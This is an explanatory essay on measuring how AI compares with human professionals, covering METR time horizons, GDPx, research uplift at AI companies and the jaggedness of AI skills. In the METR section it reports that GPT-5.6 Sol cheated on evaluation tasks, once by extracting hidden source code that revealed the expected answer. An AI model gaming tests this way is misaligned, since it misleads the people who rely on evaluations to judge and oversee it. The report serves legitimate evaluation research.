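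GDPval also makes the work easier than it would be in an office, because the prompt contains everything the AI needs to know. The research firm SemiAnalysis released a harder test called GDPx in November 2026. In one finance task, an AI working on a fund's purchase of a snack company has to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the tasks across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

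A score of 12% on GDPx doesn't mean that AI is only 12% of the way to doing office work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% on the test, and that safety filters lowered its score in some fields. According to OpenAI, the same model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks. The two tests differ in difficulty and marking, and neither score shows how AI compares with professionals unless they attempt the same tasks under the same time limit. The startups that wrote the GDPx tasks also sell training data to AI companies, so they have a reason to choose tasks that current models fail. Still, an AI that can write a good memo from a complete brief clearly can't always find the facts itself.

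### Performance and adoption

AI may be able to do a job well years before many people use it for that job. We can tell a shortfall in performance from a delay in adoption by imagining an employer who hands the whole job to AI tomorrow, pays whatever it costs and accepts all the legal risk. Anything that still goes wrong is a problem with performance. Other obstacles, such as cost and legal risk, delay only adoption.

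Rare cases are mostly a performance problem. A car that can't handle ice will crash on it even if the law allows it on the road. But rarity also makes good performance hard to prove. If human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a company would need about 14 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars were safer. If it then changed its software substantially, it might have to start counting again. This delays adoption, even though the cars may have been safe all along.

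Reliability is part of performance, and achieving it can add years to AI's passage from weak human performance to far beyond the best humans. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that AI's results on software tasks fit a model in which the chance of failure is constant for each minute of work. Under this model, an AI that completes eight-hour tasks half the time can complete tasks of about two and a half hours 80% of the time, and tasks of about seven minutes 99% of the time.

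For the AI to become 99% reliable on eight-hour tasks, its time horizon would have to grow 69-fold, or about six doublings. That would take about three and a half years at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, and less at the faster pace of 2026. A company that can tolerate frequent failures could therefore use AI for this work years before one that can't.

The time needed to specify and check work mainly delays adoption. Margondai and colleagues note that claims of AI completing GDPval tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply are based only on the cost of running the model. Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours, and using AI means spending an hour explaining the task and an hour checking the result. If 60% of the results are unusable and the professional has to start again, the average task still takes 6.2 hours of human time. If only 15% are unusable, it takes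 about 3 hours. As the AI improves, it goes from saving little labour to saving more than half, but the two hours of explaining and checking keep the saving far below a hundredfold.

Better performance would also reduce these extra hours. An AI that found the facts it needed in the company's files would need a shorter explanation, and a more reliable one would need less checking. So the division isn't exact, though an employer willing to pay for the extra hours could use the AI right away.

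Liability delays only the adoption of AI and doesn't affect how well it performs. If an AI misses a tumour, someone has to be held responsible, so a hospital may want a doctor to sign every diagnosis even after the AI has become more accurate than the doctor.

Driving shows how far adoption can lag behind ability. eWeek reports that Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Over the period that IIHS studied, its driverless cars were already crashing a third as often as human drivers, yet people in the same places drove 222 billion miles, more than 4,000 for every mile Waymo drove. Waymo's share of traffic was therefore a poor measure of how well its cars drove.

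## Software engineering and AI research

Much of AI research is software engineering, such as writing training programs, launching experiments and finding out why they crashed. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth studying and what the results mean. AI is much better at the engineering than at these judgments, so how it compares with humans depends on which kind of work a test covers.

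### How METR times a task

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of AI's progress in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, using a success rate of 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI's 50% time horizon. METR hires people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, it counts as a 2-hour task. Each AI attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

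A simple curve of this kind is

success rate = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 16 hours, the AI completes half of all 16-hour tasks, 80% of 4-hour tasks and 94% of 1-hour tasks. The curves METR fits can be steeper or flatter than this one.

A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents, models that can use tools and take many steps in a row, are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one 16-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so running it again would have helped only with that last third.

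The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are far from the bottom of the human range, but they know nothing about the project they are working on. METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in 2 hours. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

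A time horizon alone isn't enough to place an AI within the range of human performance, because METR bases a task's length only on successful human attempts. If half of skilled engineers fail at a 16-hour task, an AI that completes it half the time is as reliable as they are and probably faster. If nearly all of them succeed, the same AI is much less reliable than a typical engineer.

### The latest time horizons

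*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for the first five models below. The last row is METR's result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
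| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours or more |

METR (2026) calculated in January that time horizons had doubled every 197 days since the record began in 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. AI takes 14 months to go from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks at 131 days per doubling, and less than 10 months at 89 days.

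However, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, length made hardly any difference to how hard a task was for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

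This makes the recent acceleration more impressive. AI's time horizon doubled about every 6 months between GPT-4 and o1, when AI was mostly crossing the easy stretch. It then doubled about every 3.5 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, even though AI was past that stretch.

The recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding few months could be a statistical artefact. Some acceleration over the longer period since o1 was probably real, because the time horizon doubled in less than 5 months on average even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours.

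By June the estimate could depend more on METR's rules than on the model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
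|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated time horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal capabilities index, assuming that the old relation between index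 scores and time horizons still holds.

### Higher success rates and messier work

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most employers. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the central problem with generative AI has been reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours.

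The gap between 4 hours and 16 is two doublings, or nearly 9 months at 131 days per doubling. METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, so the extra wait for 80% success isn't getting longer on its tasks.

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. A computer can score all of them, none requires dealing with other people or agents, and a single mistake has severe consequences in very few of them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

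OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting a curve like METR's to these four percentages gives a rough time horizon for real work. The 50% time horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every 5 months. The 80% time horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The agents got better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

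The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curve far below two hours, where the OpenAI percentages begin. But after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and finds slow growth at that success rate. For Google the figure is about 9 minutes. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

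Part of that gap comes from timing different people. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows a project well may be up to ten times as fast as the contractors METR hires, who are new to it. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to about 3-fold, and messier work could easily account for the rest.

OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they gave agents harder tasks as the models improved, the percentages understate the improvement.

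A smaller test at Epoch AI supports the same conclusion as the company data. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, although two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### Contests with a score to beat

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, gives AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems under the same time limits. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

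The same agents did better or worse than the experts depending on the time allowed. Agents can write and test code very quickly, which helps most when time is short. People seem to have been better at using what they learned in the first few hours. These results are for 2024 models, and later models are much better at long tasks.

Anthropic has a similar test, in which a model has to speed up a small program that trains a language model. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. In 11 months, the company's models went from somewhat below that result, at 2.9 times as fast, to far above it, at 52 times as fast.

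This comparison doesn't show how much a person could achieve with more time. Anthropic's estimate covers only one day of work, and a person who makes the program 4 times faster in a day might make it 30 or 60 times faster in a month. A 52-fold speedup also means that the original program was very inefficient, so many improvements were easy.

Given more time, people have made large gains on another training program. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 since May 2024. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made it 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 1% faster, while GPT-5 and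 Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500. At that price, spending $10,000 on human work would yield an improvement of about 4%, compared with 1.5% from the best model. METR calls the budget at which AI and people achieve equal improvements the *expenditure horizon*, and AI is the better value only below it. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, though METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

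A much larger automated search has reportedly done better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list an experiment in which agents run by the company Prime Intellect exceeded the speedrun's human baseline. Because a computer can time every attempt, agents can try an enormous number of changes and keep the few that work.

### Research questions without a score

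Most research questions have no numerical score that measures whether an idea is working. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on such questions with what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The paper's authors then reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional computing for experiments and full web access.

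Each agent produced a complete paper, and the original authors rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators whether an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, and nine of the eleven who answered predicted that it would.

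The agents failed on judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or made-up data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

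The agents had six days, much less than the months the original authors had spent, but they gave up on their best ideas within the first ten hours, so lack of time doesn't explain the result. NeurIPS rejects most of the papers that people submit, so a rejection doesn't put an AI below every professional researcher. But scores of 1 and 2 would put the agents' papers near the bottom of the rejected ones.

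The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers is also a small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes. Both models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which nobody has tested this way.

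### Research taste

The agents' main weakness was *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this skill by having models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The right answers came from the preferences of experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before giving final scores.

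On 92 pairs of proposals, an expert would choose the right one an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, a model could occasionally score 60% by guessing. Fable 5 did improve when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum.

The experts agreed much less before they talked, and the researchers kept only pairs that the experts said they felt strongly about. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases after discussion. An expert judging ordinary proposals alone would probably agree with colleagues less often, and the model's disadvantage might be smaller.

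Models also did badly in *TastyBench*, an early-stage project in which they read summaries of papers and predicted which would collect citations faster. The project's creators suspect, though, that citations are a poor measure of good research. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

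Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes what OpenAI's researchers said when the company asked them who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

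For both models, the researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Researchers may well remember their own contributions better than a program's, so these accounts could understate what Codex did. But the accounts suggest that AI had begun to contribute ideas in one area within two months. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

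### Who does the work inside AI companies

OpenAI's figures also show how much an agent's success depends on the kind of work. The rates below for particular tasks come from OpenAI and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those for broader categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

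| Work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

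Code is near the bottom of the table, even though AI does well on coding tests. Code for a company's own systems has to work with a lot of other code, and an agent may need to know things nobody has written down. The tasks in different rows also differ in length, so the table doesn't show that coding is harder for AI than analysis of the same length.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own progress, based on its own definition and measurements.

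Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Models may overrate work by similar models, but an equal bias in both months couldn't make a flat trend look like such a steep rise.

METR's November investigation, as quoted by Zvi, describes a more modest role for AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary. The two accounts are compatible if "led" includes projects in which people frequently stepped in.

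Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Like Anthropic's 26%, this was the company's own judgement, but it concerned the speed of progress, whereas Anthropic's figure is a share of the work. AI could do a quarter of a company's research tasks without noticeably speeding up progress if other tasks were limiting it.

### How much faster AI makes researchers

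*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. Estimates of it conflict, partly because people are bad at judging their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Partly for this reason, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

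AI tools have improved greatly since the 2025 trial, and a newer experiment measured part of that improvement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to speed up a program that adapts an existing model to a new use. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

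The 1.8-fold gain compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, and the gain over working without AI could be larger or smaller. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were unaided, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, as the tools in the 2025 trial did, Fable 5 made them less than 1.8 times as fast as they were unaided. The pilot also used a task with a clear numerical goal, which is the kind of task AI does best.

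Another way to estimate how much AI tools help is to ask people what they would give up to keep them. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If the remaining 60% could do the whole team's work with agents, the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, Infobae reports. Both results are opinions about hypothetical trades, so they share the weaknesses of other surveys.

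Some people try to infer uplift from the amount of code a company produces. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could complete only twice as many projects and write only twice as much useful code. If a company's code output grows much more than that, either the other work wasn't a strict bottleneck or much of the new code is less valuable.

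Thomas Kwa, a co-author of METR's original paper on time horizons, used reasoning of this kind to estimate uplift at Anthropic. The estimate was his personal opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. One response to Kwa illustrates why lines of code are a poor guide to uplift. AI may let a company test many more product ideas, while the share of good ideas stays the same. The company then writes far more code, much of it for ideas it drops.

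Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they conducted about 15 interviews and tried to measure progress itself. They found that scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

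AI assistance may not explain all of the increase. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and thought AI probably explained most of the increase. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

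AI slowed researchers down in the 2025 trial, but the evidence from 2026 strongly suggests that it no longer does. AI has probably sped up work at Anthropic by a factor of 1.5 to 2 overall, and by more for coding alone. DeepMind's report suggests that not every leading company had gained as much by October.

### Each skill's place in the range

Nobody has tested the weakest or the best AI researchers on most of these tasks, so the comparisons below are with working professionals.

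| Skill | AI compared with professionals in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program nobody has optimised | Above, for a day's work | Anthropic's training-speed test |
| Self-contained coding tasks of about a day | Within | METR's time horizons |
| The engineering for a research project | Within | Shadow evaluations, OpenAI's success rates |
| Improving a heavily optimised program | Within, unless AI gets a very large budget | NanoGPT speedrun |
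| Contributing key ideas for a new model | Mostly below, with the first exceptions | OpenAI researchers' accounts |
| Judging research proposals | Below | TASTE |
| Answering an open-ended research question | At or below the bottom | Shadow evaluations |

If the range starts from beginners instead, AI has probably reached it on all of these skills. Somebody who couldn't follow the proposals in TASTE would have to guess and score about 50%, and few beginners could run hundreds of experiments or write a conference paper of any quality in six days.

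AI is not yet clearly superhuman even at speeding up programs. Models made only small gains on the NanoGPT program after volunteers had worked on it for almost two years. Showing that AI is far beyond the best engineers would require giving both the same unoptimised program, and giving the engineers enough time to run out of ideas.

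## Why a whole job crosses differently from its parts

AI is already better than working professionals at some of the skills used in AI research and worse at others. Most jobs are like this, so the date when AI reaches human level at a job depends on how we combine its scores on the job's separate skills into one.

Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*, a word that caught on after a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. How hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

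### How uneven AI's skills are

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring jaggedness in human standard deviations. They work through an example with two of Google's models, a mathematics competition called AIME and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|
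| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above people | 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above people | 0.47 above | 0.91 |

The last column is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. With two tasks, that is half the difference between the two scores. A model equally far above people at every task would have a standard deviation of 0.

Much of the drop in measured jaggedness from 1.50 to 0.91 could come from the mathematics test. AIME has only 15 questions, and a perfect score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29, so its lead in mathematics could hardly grow while its visual reasoning caught up. That human average also comes from strong students. Compared with ordinary adults, its lead in mathematics would be much larger, and so would the jaggedness.

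Some of AI's weakest points are things almost everyone can do. In early 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* judged AI superhuman at reading and recalling information, but worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. AI also did badly at running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam it. VentureBeat quotes Stanford researchers who observed that models could win Olympiad gold but couldn't reliably tell the time. Margondai and colleagues report that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Models have improved since, so some of these gaps have probably closed.

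### One history, two crossing times

Suppose a job needs four skills, each scored so that 0 is weak human performance and 1 is the best human's. AI starts improving at the four skills in years 0, 1, 2 and 5, and its score on each counts as 0 until then. It takes two years to go from 0 to 1 on each skill, then keeps improving at the same rate.

| Year | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Average | Weakest |
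|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.125 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The average score across the four skills reaches 1 after about 3 years 8 months, because the scores on the first three then add up to 4 and make up for the fourth, which AI hasn't begun to learn. If performance on the job depends only on the weakest skill, AI enters the human range in year 5 and leaves it in year 7, when its other three skills are far above the best human's.

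Someone who tests the skills separately will see steady progress for seven years. Over the same period, an employer who only wants to know whether AI can do the job will see no progress for five years, then watch it go from useless to the level of the best human in two. The change will therefore seem more sudden to the employer.

The different starting dates also help explain why mixed abilities so often average out within the human range, a puzzle raised in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If all four skills had started together, their average would have crossed the human range in 2 years. Because they started at different times, the average took nearly twice as long, although AI progressed just as quickly at each skill.

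For most jobs, a plain average overstates AI's ability, because a skill at 3 can make up for one at 0. A surgeon who can't hold a scalpel can't operate, however much anatomy they know. One fix is to count any score above 1 as 1. The average then climbs to 0.75 in year 4, stays there for a year and reaches 1 in year 7. Under both rules, AI now matches the best human at the whole job in year 7, but the crossing takes seven years by the capped average and two by the other rule.

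### Rules between the average and the weakest skill

The choice of rule makes a large difference for real models too. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 on ten mental abilities. It got full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combined the ten scores in several ways:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
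|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so low scores reduce it more than they reduce an ordinary average, and they reduce the harmonic mean even more. One zero should strictly make the geometric mean zero as well, but Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with a tiny number. Replacing it with 1% would give about 39%, so the exact figure means little.

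Fourati considers raising GPT-5's worst score, memory storage, from 0% to 30% and leaving everything else alone. The average rises by only 3 points, but the geometric mean goes from 16% to about 55%. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) calls a weakness like this a *reverse salient*, a historian's term for the one problem that holds back a whole system. Solving it can allow a lot of progress at once.

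Economists have similar rules for production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as "weak links", which means that doing more of one can't fully replace another. In a simple case of their formula, someone who does amounts *a* and *b* of two tasks produces

output = 1 / (1/a + 1/b)

If both amounts are 1, output is 1/2. If AI then does an infinite amount of the first task, output only rises to 1, because the second task still limits it.

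In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb instead multiply the tasks' qualities together. The name comes from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If we multiply the four skills in the worked example, then after year 5 the job goes from 0 to 1 in less than three months, because the other three skills are so far above human level that the fourth only has to reach about 0.11. This result makes sense only if extra quality in one task can make up for poor quality in another. If each number is the chance of getting a step right, it can't exceed 1, and the job takes the full two years.

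Gans and Goldfarb also point out that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest. The worker presumably does those better than before, which raises the standard AI has to meet to take over the whole job.

The order of the tasks also matters. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), AI becomes more valuable when it can do several neighbouring steps in one block. Suppose a job has five steps and a person has to check the work whenever AI hands it back. If AI can do every step except the third, the person does that step and makes two checks. Once AI can do the third step too, the person only needs to make one check at the end. Improving AI at a single step can therefore save much more labour than that step took.

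### Gradual tasks and sudden jobs

The largest study of AI on ordinary work tasks, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found gradual progress. Experienced workers judged AI's answers on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the share of answers that needed no editing rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025. AI improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, instead of suddenly mastering one length after another.

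Even this progress looks slow or fast depending on the measure. The failure rate takes more than two years to halve, but the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Both can be true because the success rate is only about 7 points lower on tasks ten times as long, so a slightly better model can do much longer tasks at the same success rate.

Whole projects may still change suddenly. Suppose a project consists of ten of these tasks and fails if AI gets any of them wrong:

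| Success on each task | Success on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 88% | 28% |
| 97% | 74% |

The last two rows use the range that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030 if the trend continues. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they probably cluster in the hardest projects, which would make success on a whole project more common than the table suggests. Still, the calculation illustrates how AI could do most individual tasks acceptably and fail at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, the failure rate that MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* reports.

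The study may also miss the worst gaps. It included only tasks on which AI would save at least 10% of the time, according to GPT-4's estimates, so it left out tasks where AI seemed to be no help. Those tasks are the most likely to hold back a whole job.

Employers can start using AI before the last gap closes, however. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey expects firms to redesign jobs around what AI does well. In the worked example, an employer could give the fourth skill to a person and the other three to AI. Under the weakest-skill rule, the three-skill job enters the human range in year 2 and leaves it in year 4, three years before the original job does.

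Morris and colleagues suggest that AI with very uneven abilities is more likely to work alongside people, who do what it can't. AI with more even abilities might have little effect on employment until it becomes cheaper than people for the same work, and then replace them quickly. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the worked example, where the job looks safest just before AI starts on the last skill.

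Causing harm may not require every skill. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can break the whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system.

### Copies, speed and price

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, often faster and more cheaply than it could hire people. Copies of a model that is only as good as a median researcher might therefore produce more than the best team in the world, even though every member of that team is better than any single copy.

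Suppose the best team has 20 people, each ten times as productive as a median researcher, so together they do the work of 200 median researchers. A company running 1,000 median-level copies of an AI at ten times human speed has the equivalent of 10,000. If the copies' work simply adds up, the company produces 50 times as much as the best team, even though the quality of the AI's work is in the middle of the human range.

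Much of the speed could come from things other than faster thinking. Redwood Research gets its guess of 50 times human speed by multiplying a factor of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for adjusting the computing used per step and switching to a cheaper, faster model where possible. The product is 60, which Redwood rounds down.

Extra copies are most useful when a good result is easy to recognise. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and a computer can check it, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof. But copies of one model are not independent, because they tend to fail on the same problems. They may also produce similar ideas. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance raised each worker's output by 50% and improved the quality of the text,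 but made the results much more similar.

Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, and 20 of those days go to steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. Unlimited copies of an AI could reduce the other 80 days to almost nothing, but the project would still take 20 days, only five times as fast as before. If those 20 days consist of thinking, copies that think at 50 times human speed could shorten them to less than half a day. If they are spent waiting for a model to train, faster thinking would not shorten them.

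AI research involves a lot of this waiting, because experiments need scarce computing power. The copies need it too, so running more of them can leave less for experiments. If a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a week, adding a thousand researchers won't let it run more, though they may choose better ones. Morris and colleagues note that AI could get more research out of the same hardware by becoming very good at scheduling experiments and making programs more efficient.

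*Some Simple Economics of AGI* attributes the bottleneck in checking AI work to the extremely uneven abilities of current systems. If you can't predict where an AI will fail, you have to check everything it does.

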